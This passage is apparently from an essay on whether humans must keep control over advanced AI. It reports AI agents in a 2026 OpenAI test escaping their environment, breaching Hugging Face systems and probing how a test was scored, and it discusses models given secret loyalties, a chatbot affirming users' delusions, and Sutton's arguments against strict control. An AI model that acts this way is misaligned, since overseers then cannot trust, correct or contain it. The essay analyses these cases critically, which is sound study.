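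Suppose the designers had told Robbie the hotel was worth exactly +10. Waiting could not improve on that, and if there was a 5 per cent chance that Harriet would stop the booking by mistake, waiting would be worth only 9.5. A robot that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable the switch, even when its objective is correct.

The argument assumes that Harriet judges well. If she makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, stopping good bookings and approving bad ones, waiting is worth 18 − 26*e*. Booking without her is worth 10, so Robbie does better by ignoring her once she is wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people spotting fake hotel reviews were wrong 45 per cent of the time. If Harriet were wrong as often, waiting would be worth only 6.3. So even a robot built as Russell proposes has less reason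 to accept correction as it becomes better than people at the task, or as people lose their own judgement. The fourth kind of control therefore helps to protect the second.

Robbie's uncertainty may also disappear as it learns more about Harriet, leaving it less to gain from asking her. That would be harmless if it had learned correctly, but if its designers had given it a false picture of how people reveal their preferences, it could become confident and wrong. Companies also don't build today's AI systems on Russell's plan. They train them on enormous amounts of text and then reward them for good answers or completed tasks. This training need not leave a system uncertain about what people want.

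Russell's argument shows that people can safely do without the ability to correct an AI system only if its objective is right from the beginning and stays right, though it doesn't show that every powerful AI would resist correction.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models went well beyond what anyone had authorised them to do during internal cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says their actions did not match the goals of the tasks it had set them.

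The behaviour had begun in May, more than two months earlier, according to the security news site CyberScoop. OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. So the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of the weeks when someone could have prevented the attack.

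None of these accounts suggests that the agents set out to harm Hugging Face. Fortune reported in July that they had been looking for answers that would help them pass a test, and METR judged in August that they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. In both explanations, the agents resemble Russell's coffee robot, which causes trouble by pursuing its task, without any ill will.

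Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks the public has misunderstood the incident. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that the agents did not break out of anything, because the test environment had failed completely. He blames incompetence and negligence. OpenAI had switched off its own safety controls, which he compares to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens, though he thinks this was reasonable in a test. He adds that the thousand or so agents were not a gang of hackers but one program running many times over.

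Kaplan may be right about the blame, but that doesn't make step 4 true. Step 4 is that people will keep AI under control, and a company that negligently fails to do so has still failed. His point about the single program also affects how to interpret METR's finding that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. If they were mostly copies of one model, they didn't make 700 independent decisions, and the number makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was. But a flaw in one copy is then also likely to be in all of them.

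Kaplan also says that OpenAI's software refused to help when Hugging Face tried to use it to investigate the attack. The safeguards that keep a public model within its maker's limits can hinder people trying to regain control.

The incident shows that present agents can exceed their authority, and that a leading company can fail to notice for weeks. It shows much less about superintelligence, because these agents were skilled at a particular kind of work and OpenAI was deliberately testing how far those skills went. It does not show that more capable systems will develop lasting aims of their own, and it did not test Russell's prediction that a capable system would resist being switched off. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. Correction was still possible at that point, but the same delay would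 matter more with a system that could do more damage in that time.

### Control taken for granted

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen agrees with Tegmark about intelligence but rejects the fear of losing control. In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, he calls intelligence the lever with which people created the modern world, and says that without it we would still be living in mud huts. AI can now "profoundly augment human intelligence", so he considers developing and spreading it a moral obligation. He says that people own and control AI, as they do any other technology, and calls the idea that it might decide to kill everyone a "category error". He argues that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is only mathematics and code, has no goals, and is no more likely than a toaster to come alive.

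Andreessen thinks that control comes with the technology and nobody has to do much to secure it, not that people would benefit from an AI they didn't control. But Russell's argument doesn't require a machine to be alive or to have evolved. The Future of Life Institute makes the same point with a heat-seeking missile. The simplest description of the missile's behaviour is that it has the goal of hitting its target, and it is dangerous whether or not it is conscious. Owning a machine doesn't mean controlling it either, since OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

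Andreessen wrote when most AI products only answered questions, which made the comparison with a toaster easier to defend. He also fairly asked the people he calls doomers what observation would prove them wrong. Researchers can test whether agents break rules when doing so helps them with a task, and the July incident supports the view that some do. They can't test in advance whether a superintelligence would kill everyone. But Andreessen should also answer his own question, because he doesn't say what would persuade him that people had lost control. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", and if it does, a mistake about control would be very harmful.

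He questions the motives of people who are paid to worry about AI. His own firm invests in technology companies, so readers who discount those people's arguments because of their financial interest would have the same reason to discount his.

A more moderate essay, published in the online magazine Persuasion in July 2026, responded to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence. The writer argues that the claim becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". Someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but others could use it to develop a vaccine quickly, or perhaps one that works against all such viruses. AI might also help with asteroids, climate change and failing power grids.

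The better outcome may well be more likely, but that doesn't remove the need for control. If a treatment cured nine patients out of ten and killed the tenth, doctors would still look for a way to stop it in time. The writer would probably agree, since the essay supports a good deal of control, with independent experts monitoring, testing and approving the more powerful systems.

The essay also disputes three assumptions behind the fear of superintelligence: that people can measure intelligence and compare it between humans and machines, that AI systems could improve themselves without limit, and that they would develop goals of their own. On the first, the writer says that calling something intelligent is a subjective judgement, like calling it beautiful, and that passing the bar exam does not make a machine competent to practise law.

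The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly objected that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people. His reply is sensible, but it doesn't explain how greater intelligence would lead to power. Bostrom has compared humanity's future to the situation of gorillas, whose fate now depends on people. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that the comparison leaves out the important part, which is what the machine could accomplish and how this would give it power over people who opposed it.

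That is the right question, and answering it doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. A system can escape its restrictions if it is better at finding gaps in them than the people overseeing it, even if it is bad at other work, such as practising law. The agents in July were good enough at this to get out of a test, but nowhere near good enough to take power over anyone.

On the second assumption, the *Persuasion* article points out that programs have helped to write other programs since the early days of computing, and that nearly every improvement process eventually levels off. Both points are true, but improvement might level off far above human ability, as it seems to have done in chess. People could also lose control of a system that never improved itself. The article adds that AI is now easier to understand than older software, because users can read a chatbot's reasoning while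 it works. This helps if somebody reads the reasoning and if the displayed text reflects what determined the answer, but OpenAI had warning signs for weeks and did not act on them.

### Welcoming a successor

Others expect people to lose control and think this could be good. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave four reasons: no government or organisation decides for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

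Sutton's first reason is weaker than it looks, because countries have sometimes restrained a technology without a world government, as when they agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. His last reason is doubtful among people, since the most intelligent person in a country seldom runs it. It is more convincing between species, though even there, according to the collective-brain theory, much of the credit belongs to shared knowledge. Sutton's reasons make a loss of control plausible but not inevitable.

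He also thinks people should be proud of their successors. In his view, the universe has gone from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and is now entering an age of designed beings. People can choose to see these beings as their offspring or as strangers. He is open to change because he thinks humanity's record is poor.

Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports on a 2023 talk in which Sutton doubted that strict control over AI's goals was essential or even advisable. He thought it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, though he didn't want to give self-driving cars their freedom. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google agreed with much of this, and added that smarter beings have almost never exterminated less smart ones. But people have hunted many species to extinction, including the great auk, and have unknowingly wiped out others by clearing their habitats.

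In an interview with IBM, Sutton compared AI to a child that parents guide and teach until it becomes independent. He warned that treating AI systems as adversaries might give them every reason to resist. But Russell's coffee robot would still have a reason to resist being switched off, however well people treated it, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. A child also starts with much the same emotions as its parents, which the designers of an AI can't count on.

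Patel agreed with Sutton's four steps but not with his optimism. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He therefore thought that feeling related to our successors isn't enough. He suggested treating AI somewhat as good parents treat their children, who are taught to be honest and to refuse harmful requests but don't have their whole careers planned for them. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on, then proposed that people seek voluntary rather than imposed change.

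This weakens Sutton's case against control considerably. If change has to be voluntary, people must be able to refuse it, which requires being able to stop the system or change society's course. It is also hard to see how a succession could be both inevitable and voluntary. Sutton's real objection may be to a few people controlling AI on behalf of everyone else. In *The future of AI*, he says people should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek decentralised cooperation instead. One can share that worry and still want people in general to be able to refuse change.

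### Living well under an AI

Tegmark himself has described futures in which people live well without being in control. His *Life 3.0* contains twelve scenarios for what might follow the development of advanced AI, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a line or two. Six of them bear on whether people need control.

| Scenario | What is in charge | How people live |
|---|---|---|
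| Benevolent Dictator | An AI that enforces strict rules | Well enough that most of them approve |
| Protector God | An AI that hides so well that many doubt it exists | Happily, and feeling in control of their own destiny |
| Gatekeeper | People, except that an AI prevents anyone from building another superintelligence | With robot helpers, but no further technological progress |
| Libertarian Utopia | Nobody, since property rights keep the peace between people and superintelligences | In peace, alongside the machines |
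| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI | Like animals in a zoo, lamenting their fate |
| Enslaved God | The people who confine a superintelligence | Well or badly, depending on those people |

If the first four are possible, control is not strictly necessary for benefit. People under the Benevolent Dictator can't correct the AI, stop it or change course, but most of them are content. So a defender of step 4 can't say that an AI nobody controls is bound to be harmful.

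People have no more control under the Benevolent Dictator than under the Zookeeper. They fare better only because the AI has different aims. If the dictator's aims had a small flaw, or changed over a century, people might end up in the Zookeeper scenario with no way out. The Libertarian Utopia is little safer, because property rights protect the weak only while something makes the strong respect them.

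How much this matters depends on how likely the AI's makers are to succeed and how bad failure would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 90 per cent chance that the AI's aims are good. If they are, an AI that nobody can correct brings a benefit of 100. A correctable AI brings only 80, because people sometimes block good decisions. But they also catch four out of five serious flaws, which reduces the chance of disaster from 10 to 2 per cent. If a disaster costs *D*, the average results are

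without correction: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × *D* = 90 − 0.1*D*

with correction: 0.98 × 80 − 0.02 × *D* = 78.4 − 0.02*D*.

Keeping the ability to correct the AI is better if *D* is more than 145, that is, if the disaster is more than about one and a half times as bad as the success is good. Most people would surely say extinction is worse than that. But if the disaster were only a disappointing government, the uncontrolled AI would be the better choice on these figures. Control is best thought of as insurance, which is worth most when people know least about the system's aims and can't recover from a mistake.

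Control may also be valuable in itself. Voting, arguing and running their own affairs are among the things people love about civilisation, and a society that gave these up would have lost some of what Tegmark wanted AI to enhance. The Protector God tries to avoid this loss by preserving people's *feeling* of control. They might be perfectly happy, but they would be wrong about who governs them, which is the most important fact of their political lives. Philosophers have long disputed whether this kind of mistake harms people. These people have certainly lost the fourth kind of control, because they can't judge an arrangement that they don't know exists.

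Some people who build AI already seem resigned to such a future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that rule by an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, was not his preferred outcome. But he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and thought it was better than everyone dying. She complains that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. Her evidence is a few weeks of conversations in San Francisco, which is too little to show how common the attitude is. Others in the industry reject it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

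An electorate might freely choose such a government, studying the dictator's record and handing over power by a large majority in a fair vote. That would seem to meet Sutton's demand that change be voluntary. But unlike an ordinary government, this one would not have to face another election, so the voters' grandchildren would live under the same AI even if they objected to it.

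## Who holds control

People would meet the condition in step 4 of Tegmark's argument if they could direct, correct and stop every AI system they build, but the condition doesn't specify which people. A tax office, a police force and an army could all run on AI that perfectly obeys one family, leaving other citizens with no control over it. The table combines the two questions that Hawking and his co-authors raised in 2014: whether anyone can control AI, and who does.

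| | Broadly held | Narrowly held |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Citizens, firms and governments all direct AI systems and can check one another. Most people gain, but criminals have AI too. | A small group directs AI that does as it is told. Everyone else lives as well as the group allows, and can't remove it. |
| Not controllable | Many owners release systems that none of them can recall. The systems compete, and nobody chooses the outcome. | One company or state builds a system that escapes it. Its leaders end up as powerless as everyone else. |

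Who owns the AI matters a great deal in the top row but little in the bottom row, where the owners can't direct it. Tegmark concludes that civilisation would flourish, but that requires either the top left outcome or a small group in control that stays generous. So besides making AI controllable, people must prevent a few of their number from seizing control of it, and must avoid slowly losing their influence even if no one seizes control.

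### A coup with few accomplices

In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers, a small group with loyal AI would no longer need their cooperation.

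A rough calculation shows how much this need for cooperation protects against plots. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of going along with it and keeping quiet. The chance that all of them do is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance is about 90 per cent. Real plots can survive a few refusals, so the first figure is too low, but the difference would still be very large.

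Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways a few people could gain command of such a workforce. Leaders might replace their staff with AI that is loyal to them personally instead of to the law, leaving no officer to object to an unlawful order. Someone training a model might give it a secret loyalty that tests don't reveal, and if AI builds the next models, they might inherit it. Or a company that had automated its research might get far ahead of its rivals, giving a few executives sole use of the best systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

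Davidson described three ways to seize power in a podcast interview, Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025). Plotters could subvert an existing army, build AI-controlled forces of their own, or win an election and then use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Making AI more obedient would not prevent any of these, and might make them easier, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants is more useful to plotters unless its designers have also trained it to refuse unlawful orders.

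Nobody has carried out a coup like this, so any estimate of its likelihood is a judgement. Successful coups have been very rare in rich, long-established democracies, but perhaps partly because they need many accomplices, and AI would remove that need. Plotters could do without soldiers only after an army had handed most of its fighting to machines, which would take years and be hard to hide. People building a private force would need factories and raw materials, which intelligence alone can't supply. Rival companies and governments would also have their own AI.

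The plotters would have to trust their machines with weapons, too. If they had misjudged the machines' aims, they could end up in the situation shown in the bottom right of the table, after removing the people who might have helped them.

These doubts apply least to elected leaders who use AI to entrench themselves, because they start with lawful authority, don't need factories, and can replace reluctant officials a few at a time. This is probably the most plausible of Davidson's three routes, at least until machines do most of the fighting.

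### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control of society without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people keep institutions on their side not only by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by doing the work that institutions depend on. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep its people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. AI could remove that reason even while people still vote and choose what to buy.

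When a factory owner replaces workers with AI because it is cheaper, competitors have to follow. Most people get their money from wages, and they influence what firms make by spending it. As wages shrink, firms sell more to one another and to the owners of AI, and have less reason to make what everyone else wants.

People might still be richer at first. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and households decide how to use 60 of them. If it grows to 1,000 units and households decide how to use 90, they have 50 per cent more, but their share has fallen from 60 to 9 per cent. This fall in share is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if automated industries outbid households for land and energy until people can no longer get what they need.

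People have so far produced nearly all songs, news and arguments, and other people have had to pass them on, so an idea that ruined everyone who believed it would tend to die out. AI systems can produce and spread far more culture than people can, and what spreads may be whatever holds attention best, even if it harms people. This also weakens voting and consumer choice, because people get many of their tastes and opinions from the culture around them.

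Kulveit and colleagues compare states that rely on AI to states that rely on oil. A government funded by oil needs little from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, and machines did the policing and paperwork, any government could be in that position. Norway, however, was already a settled democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. So accountability can survive when a government doesn't depend on taxpayers, perhaps most easily where good institutions were already in place.

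The economy, the state and culture can normally correct one another, as when voters get a government to break up a monopoly. Kulveit and colleagues think this may fail if all three change together. Rich AI companies could influence legislators, while a culture made largely by AI could persuade people that handing over more decisions is sensible.

This can happen even if every AI system does what its owner intends and has a working off switch. A factory owner, broadcaster or minister who held back alone would fall behind, so society could still lose the third kind of control, the ability to go back to living without AI.

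### Representatives, voters and revolts

Davidson is less worried about gradual disempowerment than about coups. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that it is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also denies that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. Because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, he thinks that not handing control to aligned AI could be "a grave mistake". He also asks why people couldn't deal with problems as they emerge.

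His ratio is only a guess, but he is right that delegation need not be a loss. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights may get better traffic, and can take back control of them. The argument is much weaker for decisions that people can't reverse, since they would be relying on the AI's aims being right permanently.

Another reply is that everyone could have an aligned AI to represent them. It could invest their savings, negotiate for them and warn them about harmful laws. Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, thinks this would help, but not enough, because companies and states would have representatives too (*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, 2025). Someone who sues a large company today can hope to outwit its lawyers because they are also human, but Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to the best model a company can afford.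 A company's AI systems could also share information and act together, whereas individuals' systems would be pursuing many different sets of goals.

Suppose a tenant's chance of winning a dispute with her landlord equals her share of the total effort that both sides put in. She puts in 2 units and he puts in 3, so her chance is 40 per cent. Then her AI assistant makes her ten times as effective, and his makes him forty times as effective. Their efforts now count as 20 and 120 units, so her chance falls to 14 per cent even though she is far more capable than before.

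That calculation assumes that extra intelligence always helps. If the landlord claims the tenant never paid her rent and she has a receipt, a competent assistant will find it, and the landlord's cleverer assistant can't change that evidence. In a case like this, the cheap assistant helps her more than the expensive one helps him, particularly if he could already afford a lawyer. So the limits on returns to intelligence, which counted against step 2, also protect people with weaker AI. Kulveit admits that the outcome isn't clear, and wants a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect bargaining.

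A stronger reply is that voters can keep legal control even if nobody needs their labour. A large majority could tax AI companies, pay everyone an income, or reserve certain offices for people.

Legal power can become a formality, however. The British monarch still appoints the prime minister and approves every law, but in practice decides neither. British monarchs noticed they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war with Parliament, which had him beheaded. Voters might also resist openly, but Parliament won because it could raise money and an army. Voters whom nobody needed might be unable to raise either.

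An income from the state is also less secure than a wage. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on a state payment has no other means of support if the government stops it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues' theory leaves out organised resistance. He says it includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička points out that people act on how they interpret events. For example, customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. In the same way, he argues, people's expectation of powerful AI could cause a major social upheaval before the AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity".

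Jedlička is right that a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out opposition. But people can strike or refuse to serve only while somebody needs their work, so opposition will have much more power if it starts before AI replaces them. Davidson's plan of dealing with problems as they emerge therefore works only if people recognise those problems early. Gradual disempowerment is a real danger but far from inevitable, and much depends on whether people secure their legal rights and a share of the wealth while institutions still need them.

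### Persuasion at machine speed

Voting gives people control only if they can judge for themselves what they are voting for. AI that is better than any human at changing minds could weaken that control. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about British policy. They then chatted by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated the statement again. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included the top tenth of entrants in an online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.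 The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

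Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. It still beat them by 4.1 points. But when the AI had to write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can fit into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was giving false information.

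In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The participants had also agreed to take part in paid studies and were talking to strangers. A canvasser at the door or a friend might do better against AI, and busy voters might not read its messages at all.

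So one conversation is unlikely to change an election months later. But campaigns can send messages just before a vote, and people talk to chatbots repeatedly. Nobody yet knows whether repetition makes the effect last.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the benefits could go to rich campaigns that can afford the best AI, or to small charities that could never afford professional persuaders. The benefits could also go to the companies that supply the AI, because even if every campaign had equal access, a supplier could decide which positions its models can be used to promote. Many people in a society can therefore use AI while only a few control it, which the two-by-two table does not show.

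Personal data may give the companies that hold it less power to persuade than people fear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting results from earlier experiments on personalisation. One found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects and that factual detail mattered much more. If the second is right, the quality of the model matters more than what its owner knows about each voter.

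### Asking a chatbot what to do

People can also hand over their judgement when nobody is trying to persuade them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They searched for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't express their values.

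They didn't count the loss of a skill by itself. For example, someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost none of the judgement under study. This makes their subject close to the fourth kind of control, people's command of their own judgement.

One AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would still have 76,000 such cases a day.

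Moderate cases were much more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those on health and less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

The AI emphatically agreed with users who already thought that they were prophets or that someone was spying on them more often than it introduced a false belief, which it seldom did. Other users asked it for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, and it sometimes also told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some later returned and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

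Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because most people who regret taking advice don't return to the chat to say so.

Users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were much less likely to do so when they had acted on advice and regretted it. A company that trains its AI on such ratings may reward it for misleading people. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who give ratings may have changed.

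The study has important limits. It covers one company's users, and two of its four authors work for that company and used its models as judges. The main model's ratings were within one level of human raters' over 95 per cent of the time, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. Someone who asks for advice and then thinks it over for a week can also count as at risk.

The results also don't show how many people are affected. If severe cases occurred at random, someone who had three conversations a day would have about a 57 per cent chance in a year of at least one that posed a severe risk to their view of reality. If the same few troubled people accounted for nearly all severe cases, most users would never have one. Researchers would need to follow people over time to find out.

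Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study describes a link between the two papers. According to the study, people will compete with others who use AI before they compete with independent AI. If those who let AI decide get more done, they may win jobs and contracts, and much important work will then no longer express any person's values.

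### Unequal access

Even if AI makes its users more capable and leaves their judgement intact, civilisation might flourish on average while many of its members gain nothing. Unequal access is most harmful where people use the extra intelligence to compete with one another, because in an election, a lawsuit or a contest for a job, one side's gain is the other's loss. It is less harmful where others can share the results. If a wealthy laboratory finds a cure, for example, patients can benefit without having any AI themselves.

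Ownership of AI can be unequal even when people use it equally. According to Kausik, American families with incomes over $100,000 are four times as likely to own shares as those with less than $35,000. From 1980 to 2018, the income of the top tenth rose from 9.1 to 12.6 times that of the bottom tenth. These figures predate today's AI, so they don't measure its effects, but they show who would receive its profits if ownership stayed the same.

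His plan for spreading ownership would have employers invest about 8.7 per cent of wages in shares for their workers. That could work well if AI augments people, but if it replaces them, those who most need the shares will have no wages, so no employer will be buying shares for them.

### The case for wide or narrow access

Giving more people access to powerful AI makes coups harder, because plotters face opponents with AI as good as their own. Journalists and opposition parties could also use it to find corruption that a government wants to hide. But wide access increases the number of people able to cause a catastrophe, so a company that releases its best model to everyone to stop anyone dominating may arm terrorists. Restricting access reduces that number but leaves everyone else dependent on the few who have it, and a government that restricts AI to stop terrorists may make itself harder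 to remove.

People can make different choices about who controls different AI capabilities. An AI system that can design a dangerous virus would help an attacker much more than it would protect an ordinary citizen, so there is a strong case for restricting it. One that can check public accounts or explain a tenant's rights is useful to nearly everyone and hard to use as a weapon. Hacking is a harder case, because the skill that finds a weakness in a hospital's computers can be used either to repair it or to exploit it.

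People can also give the power to refuse to more bodies than the power to act. Suppose five bodies, such as a company, a ministry, a court, a parliamentary committee and an inspectorate, each independently have a 10 per cent chance of going along with an abuse of a powerful system in a given year. The chance of abuse that year is about 41 per cent if any one of them can use the system alone, but 0.001 per cent if all five must agree.

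Requiring five approvals would also delay good uses and might block some of them, which could lead to deaths in an epidemic. And the bodies may not be independent. If all five rely on the same AI model for advice, anyone who gives that model a secret loyalty may not need to corrupt the bodies separately.

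## Proposals for augmentation under control

Requiring several bodies to approve each use of a powerful AI system is one way to stop its owners from abusing it. Five broader proposals aim to let people benefit from AI while keeping control of it. They protect different kinds of control: users' ability to get a system to do what they intend, people's ability to correct or stop it, society's ability to manage without it, and users' ability to keep their own judgement. They also differ in how much of the benefit people would have to give up or wait for.

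### Tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people should build AI as a tool and refuse to build a replacement for themselves. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he would keep all three from being combined in one system. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but does nothing else. He would accept a system that answers hard questions on any subject if it doesn't act on its own.

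Aguirre's main safeguard is a limit on computation. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay, he proposes that no AI output should draw on more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in total, including those used to train the model, and that no system should run faster than 10^20 operations a second. The cap on total operations limits how capable a model can become, and the speed limit stops a permitted model from thinking vastly faster than its supervisors. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a large model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the cap would allow only about twice that much computation.

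Enforcement would rely on chips. Software crosses borders easily, but only a few companies can make the specialised chips that large AI systems need. Aguirre compares these chips to enriched uranium. Manufacturers could build in a lock that lets a chip connect only to approved chips, or run only until its permission expires. A regulator could then stop a system by not renewing the permission for its chips.

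The caps would have to fall over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model could reach the same ability with an eighth of the computation after three years. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the cap in response. He admits that cheaper hardware will make the caps harder to maintain, and that computation might eventually stop being a useful measure of danger.

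Caps are also too blunt to rule out AGI, so Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A company would pay for harm caused by such a system however careful it had been, whereas ordinary fault-based rules make it pay only if it was careless. Victims could claim the full damages from any company responsible, and individuals could in some cases be criminally liable. Developers could return to the ordinary rules by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

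Strict liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose an autonomous system earns its owner $20 million a year more than a tool would, and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. The average damage is $50 million a year, so an owner who had to pay all of it would choose the tool. But a company worth $1 billion can't pay more than that, so its average cost is only $10 million a year and the autonomous system is still more profitable than the tool. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large disasters and wants a regulator to license the most powerful systems before anyone develops them.

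These rules mainly protect people's ability to correct or stop AI. In *Engineering the future*, Aguirre also asks that people stay closely involved in what a system does and keep making the important decisions. When a system acts alone, he says, its makers should estimate the probability of failure and justify that estimate, as makers of other safety-critical products do. His rules do less to protect users' judgement, because people can still follow a tool's advice blindly, as a driver in a strange city follows satellite navigation.

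Aguirre thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefit, since biologists and chemists would still have powerful tools. He concedes that cures for some diseases would take longer, and he counts this as a real loss. But he says people could build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and "almost everyone" would still share the rewards. "Almost everyone" is too generous, because about 60 million people die each year, so a 20-year wait would bring the rewards too late for more than a billion people. His case has to rest on the risk that going ahead would end in a catastrophe from which nobody could recover.

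Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't settle for tools. He defines a tool more narrowly than Aguirre does, as an AI that only provides information, whereas an agent acts. One reason he gives is that human oversight slows an AI down. A trading program that spends half of each decision waiting for a human overseer can at most double its speed unless that wait shrinks, so a rival without an overseer will win the trades. He also cites the US Air Force, which has struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that those it has are starting to approve decisions without really checking them.

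Gwern's other reason is that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment to settle a question, or spend longer on a difficult problem. It can also just answer questions, as a tool does. So an agent with enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help should do at least as well as a tool at any task.

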